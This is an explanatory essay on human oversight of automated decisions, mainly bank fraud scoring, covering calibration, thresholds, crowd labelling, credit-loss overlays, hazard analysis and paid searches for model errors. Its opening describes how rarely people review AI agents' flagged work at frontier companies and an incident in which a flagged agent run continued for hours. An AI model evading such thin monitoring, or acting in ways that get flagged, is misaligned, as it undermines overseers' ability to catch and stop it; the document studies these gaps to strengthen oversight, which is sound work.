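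At the companies that develop the most capable models, people see very little of what the agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. That is at most about one in a million of all records on the company's most-used internal platform. Judging by OpenAI's figures, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding sessions reach a person.

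Outsiders cannot tell how good those reviewers are. Apollo has tested automated monitors at both companies by planting failures in real records of agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic has said that it did not evaluate its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

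Oversight also depends on how quickly people respond to flags. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A serious incident could also produce more flags than people can read. At 50 a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, though a company would presumably add reviewers in an emergency.

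People sometimes stop an agent. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a human maintainer stopped a harmful contribution to a software project in the institute's July 2026 incident.

### Planting threats to keep people alert

Many countries counter the prevalence effect at airports by requiring software that inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns at once that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

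Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether such planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, and one display in ten contained it. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones and pointed out the letter after each answer, students found more of the ordinary Ts, and false alarms stayed very rare.

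The benefit did not spread to other targets. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, students found more of the real Ts but no more of the Os. A third experiment, which planted one letter four times as often as the other and tracked students' eyes, may explain this. Students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often, but did not inspect more of the display. A fourth experiment suggested that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback matters less.

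If the bank plants fake invoice frauds, its investigators should get better at finding invoice fraud. This probably wouldn't help them find the trick that works only on last month's new product, because the bank can't plant a fraud it hasn't thought of. It might even draw their attention away from such a trick, although Becker and colleagues found no clear drop in detection of the letter they never planted.

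Results from more realistic tasks are mixed. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport screeners were better at finding weapons when a session contained many, and kept some of that advantage when weapons became rare again. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in earlier experiments, short bursts of frequent targets were the only one of several remedies that worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve cancer detection over having two people read each image. Using two readers costs more, but it doesn't require anyone to guess what the next cancer will look like.

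Another approach is to teach people what harmless cases look like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports that novices who learned 14 categories of permitted items, instead of a list of threats, could search simulated bags effectively. This training suits threats that nobody has listed. A bank could teach investigators what its largest customers' normal payments look like, so that unusual ones stand out. But the method has been tried only on novices in simulations, and it would probably not help investigators spot customers who have been manipulated.

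Managers can also change the rewards for finding a target. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when rewards were unequal, though prevalence had the stronger effect. Other experimenters have reduced misses by falsely telling people they had overlooked something. A bank that did this would be lying to its staff, who would eventually find out.

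### Rotation, better jobs and automatic alarms

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate the people who oversee agents, train them to recognise fatigue, and make sure they keep practising the underlying work. These proposals are sensible, but the paper does not test them. Rotation should help with the loss of vigilance, since a fresh monitor has not been watching for hours. It does less to counter the prevalence effect, because the new monitor will soon find that almost every case is harmless. Having monitors decide cases without the model for part of each week would address Bainbridge's concern more directly, because they would keep their skills.

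Better-designed work might keep people engaged for longer. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and isolating, and they could not tell whether their corrections changed anything. The researchers then added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more interesting, and a way to share examples with colleagues, which gave them a sense of community.

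The tutors understandably remained unsure whether their work mattered, since the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that better screens cannot make up for a system that doesn't change in response to what overseers report. The study had eight participants, so it can describe the job but not settle much. It focused on the tutors' experience of the work, not on how many of the assistant's errors they caught.

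Some monitoring doesn't need human attention. A drift alarm is software that compares recent totals with past ones and alerts someone when the difference is too large to be chance. The bank's model flags about 30 payments a day. If flags varied only by chance, a day with 15 or fewer would occur less than once a year, so an alarm set at 15 would catch a broken data feed quickly and rarely go off by chance. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers use such tools to track changes in how common a disease is and in the mix of patients, though their trial did not test one.

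An alarm could also use the first judgments that helped physicians so little in the heart-sound trial. If a physician working alone is right 80% of the time and makes errors independently of the AI system, the two will disagree on 26% of recordings when the system is 90% accurate and on 44% when it is 60% accurate. Software could count these disagreements, which few people would track accurately in their heads. If the system were still 90% accurate, 40 or more disagreements in 100 recordings would occur by chance less than once in 500 times. An alarm set at that level would alert the hospital to the fault even if every physician had given in to the AI's advice.

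These alarms detect changes that affect many cases. If a new scam raised the number of $5 million frauds from ten to 20 a year, no daily total would visibly change. Narrower counts might help. The bank could track first payments of more than $400,000 to new accounts, where ten extra cases would be easier to see, but only if someone had already realised that those payments needed watching.

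## Adjusting probabilities, thresholds and forecasts

A drift alarm can alert a bank to a change, but someone still has to decide how to respond. The calibrator can move the threshold, correct the model's probabilities, or adjust for something the model has no data on. Each of these changes affects every later payment, so it can prevent more losses than a year of careful overrides, or do more damage than any single investigator could.

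### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a payment has a probability p of being fraudulent. If the bank passes it, the expected loss is p × C(miss), where C(miss) is the cost of a miss. If the bank holds it, the expected loss is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Holding is cheaper when

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the bank should hold every payment with more than a 1/(1 + 99) = 1% chance of fraud. A 50% threshold makes sense only if the two errors cost the same.

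The right threshold also depends on the size of the payment. Suppose a needless hold costs $20, a missed fraud costs the whole payment, and a hold always stops the fraud. The bank should then hold a $200 payment if the chance of fraud is above 9%, a $1,980 payment if it is above 1%, and a $5 million payment if it is above 0.0004%. A single threshold for all payments will delay too many small ones or let through too many large ones.

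Emergency physicians face a similar choice when a patient arrives with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, studied 3,617 such patients at three American hospitals. They compared the physicians' decisions with simple rules based on the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, into a number from 0 to 23. They counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home but had to return within 30 days.

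| Who goes into hospital | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients who were sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the physicians chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Scores above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Scores above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Scores above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The cutoff of 7 gives the most correct decisions, but it sends home 27% of the patients who have a bad outcome. About 42% of patients had one. For every 1,000 patients, lowering the cutoff from 7 to 1 would admit about 105 more who needed admission and about 296 more who did not. This is worthwhile if missing a patient is more than about 2.8 times as bad as admitting one needlessly, which it surely is. Clinical guidelines suggest that hospitals can safely send home only patients who score 0 or 1.

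The threshold also determines when a second opinion is useful. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that consulting an expert has no value for the decision at hand unless the expert's answer could move the probability across the threshold. If the bank's threshold is 1% and a payment has a 30% chance of being fraudulent, an investigator would need evidence about 42 times as common among honest payments as among frauds to bring the probability below 1%. Unless a phone call could produce such evidence, the investigator's time is better spent on payments closer to the threshold.

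Shah and colleagues tested how much this matters with an X-ray model and five radiologists. For the 10% of cases on which a radiologist and the model disagreed most, they estimated how often the radiologist's opinion would have left the best decision unchanged. The estimate was 11% with a threshold of 1/2, 28% with a threshold of 1/6 (where a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm), and 97% with a threshold of 5/6 (where a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss). The radiologists knew just as much in all three calculations. A bank that changes its threshold should therefore also reconsider which payments it sends to its investigators.

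### Correcting for a different base rate

A threshold works well only if the probabilities it applies to are accurate, and one common error in those probabilities is easy to fix. Because frauds are rare, developers often train a model on all the frauds they have but only some of the honest payments. If 1% of a bank's transfers to new payees are fraudulent, and the developers keep every fraud but only one in 11 honest transfers, frauds make up 10% of the training data.

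The model now gives a live transfer a 20% chance of being fraudulent. In the training data, transfers with this score included one fraud for every four honest ones. But each honest transfer in that data stands for 11 real ones, so among live transfers there will be one fraud for every 44 honest ones. The correct probability is 1 in 45, or about 2%. In general,

corrected odds = model's odds × (live base-rate odds ÷ training base-rate odds)

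which here is 1/4 × (1/99 ÷ 1/9) = 1/44.

With a threshold of 5%, the bank would hold this transfer before the correction and pass it afterwards. It could get the same decisions by leaving the scores alone and raising the threshold to 37%. Correcting the scores is usually safer, because other calculations may use them. For a $10,000 transfer, the uncorrected score gives an expected loss of $2,000 instead of about $220. The calibrator must also check that nobody has already made the correction, since applying it twice would reduce the 20% score to 0.2%.

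The formula assumes that only the mix of fraudulent and honest payments has changed. That is true when developers discard honest payments at random. It may be roughly true when a known scam becomes more common, but it is false when criminals invent a new one. If the new frauds look like ordinary payments, the model will give them low scores, and scaling all the scores up or down will not separate them from honest payments.

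### Calibration curves and log-odds

Other errors in the probabilities are less regular, so the calibrator has to measure them, usually with a calibration curve. The calibrator groups past cases by their stated probability, then plots the share of cases in each group that turned out positive against the group's average stated probability. The points lie on the diagonal if the system is calibrated, and above it if the system underestimates the risk.

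Expected calibration error summarises the curve as the average gap between stated and observed frequencies, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Suppose 9,000 payments have an average score of 2%, and 1% of them are fraudulent. Another 1,000 have an average score of 30%, and 20% of them are fraudulent. The error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 percentage points.

Calibration error barely reflects rare failures. A model that gave every payment a 0.1% chance of fraud would have a calibration error of zero and be useless. The bank's real model passes 989,110 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. If it gave every passed payment a 0% chance of fraud, those payments would add only about 0.01 percentage points to the error. A calibrator who cares about expensive frauds should draw separate curves for large payments and use much narrower probability ranges at the low end, where probabilities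 of 0.001% and 0.1% call for different decisions.

To correct a bent or shifted curve, the calibrator can use the linear-in-log-odds formula. It turns a stated probability p into a corrected probability f:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

The number b moves all the probabilities up or down. The number a spreads them out if it is above 1 and pulls them together if it is below 1. Software finds the values of a and b that make the known outcomes of past cases most likely. The base-rate correction is a special case with a = 1. In the example above, b = ln(1/11) ≈ −2.4.

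Suppose past cases give a = 2 and b = 2. A stated probability of 30% has odds of 3/7, and the logarithm of 3/7 is −0.85. Doubling this and adding 2 gives 0.31, which corresponds to a probability of 58%. The same formula turns 10% into 8% and 50% into 88%. These corrections would suit someone who is right to dismiss the cases they find least suspicious but states probabilities that are too low for the rest.

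### When larger crowds miss more

Many organisations have people label their training data, and if those people miss rare cases, a model trained on the labels may learn to miss them too. Companies usually collect several labels for each case and take a majority vote. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether majority voting removes the prevalence effect.

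In their first study, Epping and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as blasts, which are cancerous, or as harmless. In one experiment, 39 students saw blocks of images in which 25%, 50% or 75% were blasts. In the other, 57 students started with balanced blocks and then saw blocks with either 10% or 90% blasts. The experimenters told the students the percentage before each block but gave no feedback during the main task. Epping and colleagues then simulated crowds by sampling up to seven students' answers for each image and taking the majority.

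In most conditions, larger crowds made fewer errors of both kinds. But when only 10% of the images were blasts, larger crowds missed more of them. The average student already missed 51% of the blasts in that condition, and voting makes a group more likely to give whichever answer its members usually give. If each person has a probability q of being right and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

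q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

which is lower than q whenever q is below 50%. For a cell that 60% of people miss, a majority of three will miss it 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71% of the time. For a cell that only 40% of people miss, a majority of seven will miss it just 29% of the time. With 90% blasts, false alarms increased with crowd size for the same reason.

Hiring more reviewers is therefore a poor way to catch rare failures if the reviewers share a tendency to say that nothing is wrong. If most of the bank's investigators would miss a certain kind of fraud, a committee of seven is more likely to miss it than a single investigator.

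### A field experiment on feedback and recalibration

The second study tested some remedies on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Epping and colleagues analysed the answers of 290 users who each labelled at least 200 images. Two thirds of the images were ones the study needed labelled, and 20% of those were blasts. The other third had known answers, and users learned after each one whether they were right.

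The researchers varied the share of blasts among the images with known answers (20% or 50%) and the way users responded (answering yes or no, or moving a slider to give a probability). Each of the four resulting conditions had 67 to 75 users. For each image, the researchers combined nine users' answers into one crowd label, and they counted a blast as missed if its label was below 50%.

Balanced feedback made misses and false alarms much more even. When half of the images with known answers were blasts, users missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms among the unlabelled images, even though only 20% of the unlabelled images were blasts. Epping and colleagues recommend that organisations also keep a separate set of test cases with the real base rate, since performance on a balanced set would give a misleading picture of live work.

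The researchers then used the log-odds formula to correct the stated probabilities, first for each user and then for the crowd. The table gives approximate miss rates in the conditions with 20% feedback.

| Type of answer | Blasts missed by individuals | Blasts missed by crowds of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35–40% | 28% |
| Stated probability | 35–40% | Between 9% and 28% |
| Probability corrected for each user | 58% | 55% |
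| Probability corrected for each user, then for the crowd | – | 9% |

Asking for probabilities helped crowds even before any correction, because a hesitant "no" of 45% pulls the average down less than a confident "no" of 5%. Correcting each user separately made the results much worse. A user who labelled 200 images saw only about 67 with known answers, of which about 13 were blasts, which left little data for estimating that user's a and b. Epping and colleagues note that such corrections can be unstable and can go too far when positive cases are rare.

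Averaging probably adds a second problem, which is that the combined estimate can be too cautious even if every user is perfectly calibrated. Suppose 20% of cells are blasts, and three people each see a different sign that is twice as common in blasts. Each of them should estimate 33%, so their average is also 33%. But the three signs together multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, from 1:4 to 2:1, so the right answer is 67%.

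The calibration curve showed that, after the individual corrections, about 75% of the cells with crowd labels between 29% and 43% were blasts. Those blasts all counted as misses because their labels were below 50%. The crowd correction had far more data because it estimated one a and one b from everyone's answers combined. It raised many of these labels above 50%. Misses fell to 9%, while false alarms rose to only about 3%. Larger crowds now missed fewer blasts, because combining more answers made the correction more reliable.

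The researchers applied the crowd correction only to answers that they had already corrected individually, so the experiment does not show whether the individual correction was worth doing. Lowering the 50% cutoff to the right value would have caught exactly the same blasts, and so produced the same improvement from 55% to 9%, because the formula never changes which of two cells has the higher label as long as a is positive. The formula's contribution was to find that value from the images with known answers.

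Finally, Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new images. The classifiers mostly repeated the pattern of errors in their labels. However, those trained on yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the labels did. The best labels with 20% feedback also produced the classifiers that missed the fewest blasts. But every classifier was less well calibrated than its labels, so an organisation that corrects its labels still has to check the model it trains on them.

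### Finding out what experts know

The log-odds formula and moving a single threshold both keep cases in the same order. If the bank's model gives a $5 million fraud a lower score than most honest payments of that size, neither method can catch the fraud without also holding most of those honest payments. To do better, the bank needs information the model lacks. Its staff may have some, but the bank first has to find out whether they do.

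Alur and colleagues devised a simple test for this and applied it to the emergency patients. They paired patients who were identical on all nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, then asked what would happen if the two patients in a pair swapped decisions. If only one was admitted to hospital and only one had a bad outcome, the swap would either create two errors or remove two. If physicians knew nothing beyond the nine inputs, both results would be equally likely.

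Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for the nine inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions would have increased errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in two. The physicians were evidently using useful information that no algorithm could extract from those inputs. They might have asked, for instance, whether the patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous but are not part of the score. Even so, simple cutoffs on the score produced more correct decisions than the physicians did.

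Extra knowledge does not guarantee better decisions. A follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), divided the patients into seven groups within which a set of simple models could not usefully distinguish one patient from another. Adding the physicians' decisions to the predictions reduced the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

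Using the physicians selectively looked more promising. Under one policy, the hospital would automatically admit or send home everyone in six of the groups, and physicians would decide only in the seventh. This would automate 86% of decisions and reduce admissions among patients who did not need them from 77% to 54%. But the share of patients with a bad outcome who were sent home would rise from 0.3% to 2.6%, or from one person to roughly eight in a test set of 724. The policy would fall short of the guidelines, which call for algorithmic rules to catch at least 99% of such patients, but a manager who looked only at average accuracy would probably choose it.

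*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) found a similar trade-off in chest X-rays. Eight leading algorithms all reported a collapsed lung in the same 148 of 500 images. Three radiologists correctly cleared 19 to 48% of the healthy patients among these, but they also wrongly cleared 7 to 27% of the patients whose lungs had collapsed. A radiologist's verdict of "healthy" therefore divides the odds of a collapsed lung by only about two or three. If the chance was 80%, it falls to about 60%. The verdict is informative, but it would not change the decision of a doctor who treats every patient with more than a 17% chance.

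### Asking for the adjustment

Once a company knows that its staff have private information, it has to add that information to the forecast without also adding their mistakes. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021), Ibrahim, Kim and Tong suggest asking staff how much the algorithm should change its forecast to allow for what only they know, instead of asking for their own forecast.

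Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 umbrellas, and a shop manager knows about a street festival that will add about 40. If the company asks for a complete forecast, the manager also has to interpret past sales, and might say 125 one day and 155 another. If it asks only about the festival's effect, the manager might say 35 or 45, making the final forecast 135 or 145. The algorithm uses past sales more consistently than the manager does, so the manager should not have to redo that part.

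Ibrahim and colleagues prove that asking for the adjustment works better when people make random errors, and that the two questions work equally well when people are perfectly consistent. The advantage grows as people become less consistent in using data the algorithm also has, and shrinks as they become less consistent in judging their private information. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

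Company records suggest that managers often adjust forecasts without having private information. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual demand at four companies. The adjustments improved average accuracy at three of them. Large adjustments tended to help, perhaps because managers made them when they knew of a specific event, but small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that managers were too optimistic about sales.

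### Banks' overlays on credit-loss models

Banks adjust model estimates on a much larger scale when they forecast how much borrowers will fail to repay. Under IFRS 9, an international accounting standard, a bank must set money aside for the losses it expects, even on loans that customers are still repaying. A model makes the first estimate from past defaults. Staff can then add an overlay, an amount for risks that the model does not capture. In June 2021, a year into the pandemic, such adjustments raised UK banks' modelled loss estimates by about 21%, according to the Bank of England.

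Overlays are meant to deal with rare and unfamiliar events, so their record is relevant to the bank's expensive frauds. The European Central Bank asked 51 banks in 2022 and 2023 how they allowed for new risks such as energy shortages, war and climate change. Its *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) reports that overlays made up about a quarter of the money set aside for loans that customers were still repaying.

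The ECB considers overlays the best available method when there is too little data for a statistical model. It ranks them above forcing a new risk into the model, which makes the model worse, and far above ignoring the risk. Many models respond only to broad economic figures such as national income. But a trade war might leave national income unchanged while bankrupting companies that depend on exports. A person who knows which borrowers those are can add an amount for them.

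According to the ECB, a third of banks lacked a sound process for overlays and relied too much on purely subjective judgment. Some used a single overlay to cover a wide range of risks. The size of overlays was also related to banks' profits before they set the money aside, while the models' estimates were not. The ECB takes this as a sign that banks were using overlays to manage the profits they reported. A correlation across 51 banks does not prove that motive, but managers clearly have a reason to do this, since they can set aside more in a good year, when profits can better absorb it, and draw on it in a bad one.

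*Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)*, a 2025 letter by David Bailey of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, reports that the better-run banks define operating boundaries for each new model, meaning the economic conditions in which they expect it to be reliable. A model trained on data from years of low inflation may fail when inflation is high, so crossing the boundary is a signal to consider an adjustment. Some banks had no such boundaries and no plans to introduce them. Bailey also encourages banks to monitor performance before and after adjustments, which would show whether the adjustments help.

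Banks have relied less on overlays as the shocks of the early 2020s have receded. *Financial reporting of European banks* (2026), a study by the audit firm Forvis Mazars, reports that overlays continued to decline in 2025. This could be because the models have improved or because managers have become less worried, and the amounts alone don't show which.

### Too few disasters to calibrate on

All these methods need data on outcomes, and the most expensive failures are rare. If the bank counts ten $5 million frauds in a year, the true annual average could plausibly be from about five to 18. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the bank would need roughly 100 such frauds, or ten years of data, and by then criminals would be using different methods. The count may also be too low, because a fraud that nobody reports is recorded as an honest payment.

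This affects the threshold formula least, because the formula depends on costs as well as probabilities, and the bank knows the size of a payment before sending it. If a needless hold costs $20 and a hold always stops the fraud, the bank should hold a $5 million payment when the chance of fraud is above 0.0004%, or one in 250,000. If the model puts the chance at one in 10,000, the bank should hold the payment even if that estimate is 25 times too high, so poor calibration is tolerable when the estimate is this far above the threshold.

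A confident error, such as giving a fraudulent payment a one in 100 million probability of fraud, is more dangerous. The calibrator can guard against this by setting a minimum probability for large payments. It takes about 3/q clean cases to support an error rate below q, so 30,000 verified large payments without a fraud would support only a probability below one in 10,000. If the bank has no more evidence than that, it has little reason to let the model go lower. Setting a minimum does not require anyone to know what the next fraud will look like, but it will send more honest customers to the phone team.

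Larger adjustments by hand are harder to defend because they carry the adjuster's bias into every case. A manager frightened by a $5 million loss might multiply all fraud scores by ten, and the same manager might divide them by ten after a month of complaints about delayed payments. Comparing results with and without the adjustment would soon show its effect on ordinary payments, but could take years to show its effect on expensive frauds. As with overrides, the bank can at least require the manager to record which fact the model lacks and what evidence would justify reversing the adjustment.

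## Anticipating scenarios the model has not seen

A calibrator learns from past losses, but a bank would rather not wait for a $5 million theft to learn from. The scenario planner's work, scenario anticipation, has five steps:

1. List the losses that the organisation most needs to avoid.
2. Trace how the system could cause each one, including through the people and software around the model.
3. Choose which scenarios to prepare for, given how bad they would be and how cheaply the organisation could prevent them.
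4. Test the system on them, for example by sending invented payments through a copy of it.
5. Fix a response: a trigger that shows the scenario may have begun, a limit on what the system may do in the meantime, a safe fallback for the affected cases, and a person with the authority to stop the system.

Several methods exist for the second step, and they find different things.

### Tracing failures through the system

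In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team maps a process, lists how each step could fail, and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, then addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

This ranking can push rare disasters down the list. Suppose the bank's team scores a $5 million invoice fraud 10 for severity, 1 for probability and 9 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 90. A data feed that sometimes drops the customer's postcode scores 3, 8 and 4, which multiply to 96, so the team would fix the postcodes first. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that the scores only give an order. A severity of 10 is worse than a 5 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning.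 The bank would do better to estimate the losses in dollars.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines how the parts of a system control one another. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it for accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. As Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, the analyst starts with losses, then identifies the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, the unsafe control actions, and finally the constraints that would prevent those actions. A control action can be unsafe because it is missing, happens when it should not, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or ends too soon.

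Suppose the bank has just launched instant payments for businesses. The fraud model can hold a payment, and an investigator can release or cancel it. To avoid annoying customers, the bank has the software release a held payment after four hours if no investigator has opened it. The table shows STPA applied to the hold.

| How the hold could be unsafe | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | The model passes a $5 million theft because its training data contain no instant payments | Hold every large instant payment to a new account, whatever its score |
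| It happens when it should not | The model holds a hospital's payroll | Let customers register payrolls in advance |
| It comes too late | The money leaves before the model has finished scoring the payment | Send no instant payment without a score |
| It ends too soon | The software releases a payment that nobody has opened | Never release a large payment automatically |

The last row describes what could be a serious weakness. Suppose investigators can review eight payments an hour and take them in order of arrival. Criminals first send 100 small payments that are sure to look suspicious, then a $5 million one. The model correctly holds all of them. The investigators need 12.5 hours to reach the large payment, but the software releases it after four hours. An FMEA could easily overlook this because no part has failed.

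The bank can test the scenario by sending 101 such payments through a copy of the system. If the large one is released, the bank needs a response. The trigger might be 20 payments held at once, which would almost never happen on a normal day with about 30 flags. The limit would then block automatic release of payments above $400,000. As a fallback, these payments would stay in the customer's account while the bank phoned the customer, and a named duty manager could suspend the product at 3 a.m. without asking anyone.

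None of these measures changes the model. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper on machine-learning products, argues more generally that developers tend to overlook controls outside the model, such as safeguards, trend monitoring and changes to the user interface.

### Starting from the disaster

In an ordinary stress test, a bank picks a scenario, such as a deep recession, and calculates how much it would lose. A reverse stress test starts with a ruinous loss, and the bank works out what could cause it. Bank supervisors in the UK and the EU expect banks to run both.

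Suppose a loss of $200 million in one weekend would ruin the bank. That would take 40 thefts of $5 million. For all 40 to succeed, the model must pass them, no other rule may stop them, and nobody must notice until Monday. The team can now ask what could cause all of this at once. Criminals might steal the passwords of a payroll company that serves hundreds of businesses, or a faulty software update might give every payment a score of zero. The team also finds that the bank has no cap on the total sent to new accounts over a weekend, though one would help in either case.

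A pre-mortem is quicker and less formal. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Before the launch, a facilitator asks the team to imagine that a year has passed and the product has been a disaster. Everyone writes down reasons separately, then the team pools them. An investigator who would hesitate to criticise a manager's project can mention the four-hour rule, because the exercise makes finding fault part of the job. But the team doesn't work through a map of the system, so a pre-mortem depends heavily on what its members happen to think of.

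### Paying people to beat the model

People can also search for failures by attacking the model directly. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, paid online workers to find web pages that a model would misclassify. They tested one model that detects hate speech and another that detects adult content. Advertisers could use these models to keep their adverts off such pages.

Ordinary checking is a very inefficient way to find the cases a model misses. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the model misses 5% of those pages, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one miss. Reading only the pages the model classifies with low confidence is quicker, but it won't find the errors made with high confidence, which are also not referred to a reviewer.

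Trusted reviewers checked the submissions from the start, but the researchers had to redesign the task several times. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the model had wrongly flagged, because these were easier to find. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the model was wrong. The researchers then made the search for missed hate speech a separate task. They paid up to 50 cents, with higher payments when the model had been more confident in its wrong answer.

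In the final version, the hate-speech model had misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of the pages that reviewers checked in a sample spread evenly across the model's confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the model had been 100% confident that the page was harmless. The errors also tended to form patterns, so fixing the cause of one might fix others. These percentages measure how productive the search was, not how often the model fails in normal use.

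Attenberg and colleagues designed the method to find errors that would otherwise stay hidden. They note that card fraud usually comes to light when the customer complains, but for a $5 million transfer the complaint may come too late. The bank could let investigators design fraudulent payments, test them on a copy of the model, and pay them a bonus that rises with the amount and the model's confidence that the payment is legitimate. It should restrict who takes part, because the exercise teaches people how to defraud the bank.

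*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a later method that gives searchers more help by showing them simple rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions. For example, if one rule is that payments to a supplier used for ten years are safe, an investigator might think of a criminal who has taken over that supplier's bank account.

### How complete the lists are

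The overlap between two teams' hazard lists gives some indication of how many hazards each team missed, though nobody can count them. In 2009, two hospital teams in the same English health trust each used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to study how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If each team found a random sample of all possible failures, each found about 17/50 = 34% of them, and the total would be about 50 × 50 / 17 = 147. Together the two teams found 83, or 56%. The real share could well be lower, because colleagues tend to think of the same obvious failures, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too small. But the estimate would be too large if the teams described the same failure in different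 words and the researchers did not match them.

Shebl and colleagues also compared the teams' lists with 22 incidents that staff at the hospitals had reported over three years. The teams had anticipated the type of failure in 13 (59%). Seven of the nine they overlooked were missed doses, the most common kind of incident. The sample is small, and all the incidents the teams had anticipated caused little or no harm, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well teams anticipate rare disasters.

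Different methods also produce different lists of risks. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) asked two matched groups of five to analyse the same service for patients taking blood thinners. One group spent two hours on a structured series of "what if" questions and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a version of FMEA and found 72. Less than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other, and the lists overlapped little with the risks that earlier investigations and staff interviews had found. Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods, which seems right because each one misses many risks.

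STPA may find more than FMEA where software is involved. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA produced more software safety requirements than FMEA but took longer. The experiment counted requirements, so it does not show what share of the real hazards either method found. STPA's results also depend on how the analyst draws the system's control structure, as *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) points out, and analysts draw it differently.

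Many organisations never produce a list of possible failures. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports that staff in hospital care for children and adolescents proposed 19 topics for FMEA over six months. They completed eight and dropped seven because participants had no time.

### What language models add

Language models could ease the shortage of time by drafting a hazard list in minutes. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several studies of older models, which had mixed results. In one, 64% of the responses contained useful information. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. In a third, only 19 to 37% of the scenarios that four leading models wrote for a related method were valid. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025)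 reports high accuracy on analyses that engineers and researchers had already done, though the models may have seen published examples of this kind in training.

Newer tools make the output more systematic. Tetteh and colleagues built one that creates a blank entry for every combination of a control action and a way it could be unsafe. The language model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. A long list can still omit the hazard that matters, for example because the model left a controller out of its description of the system.

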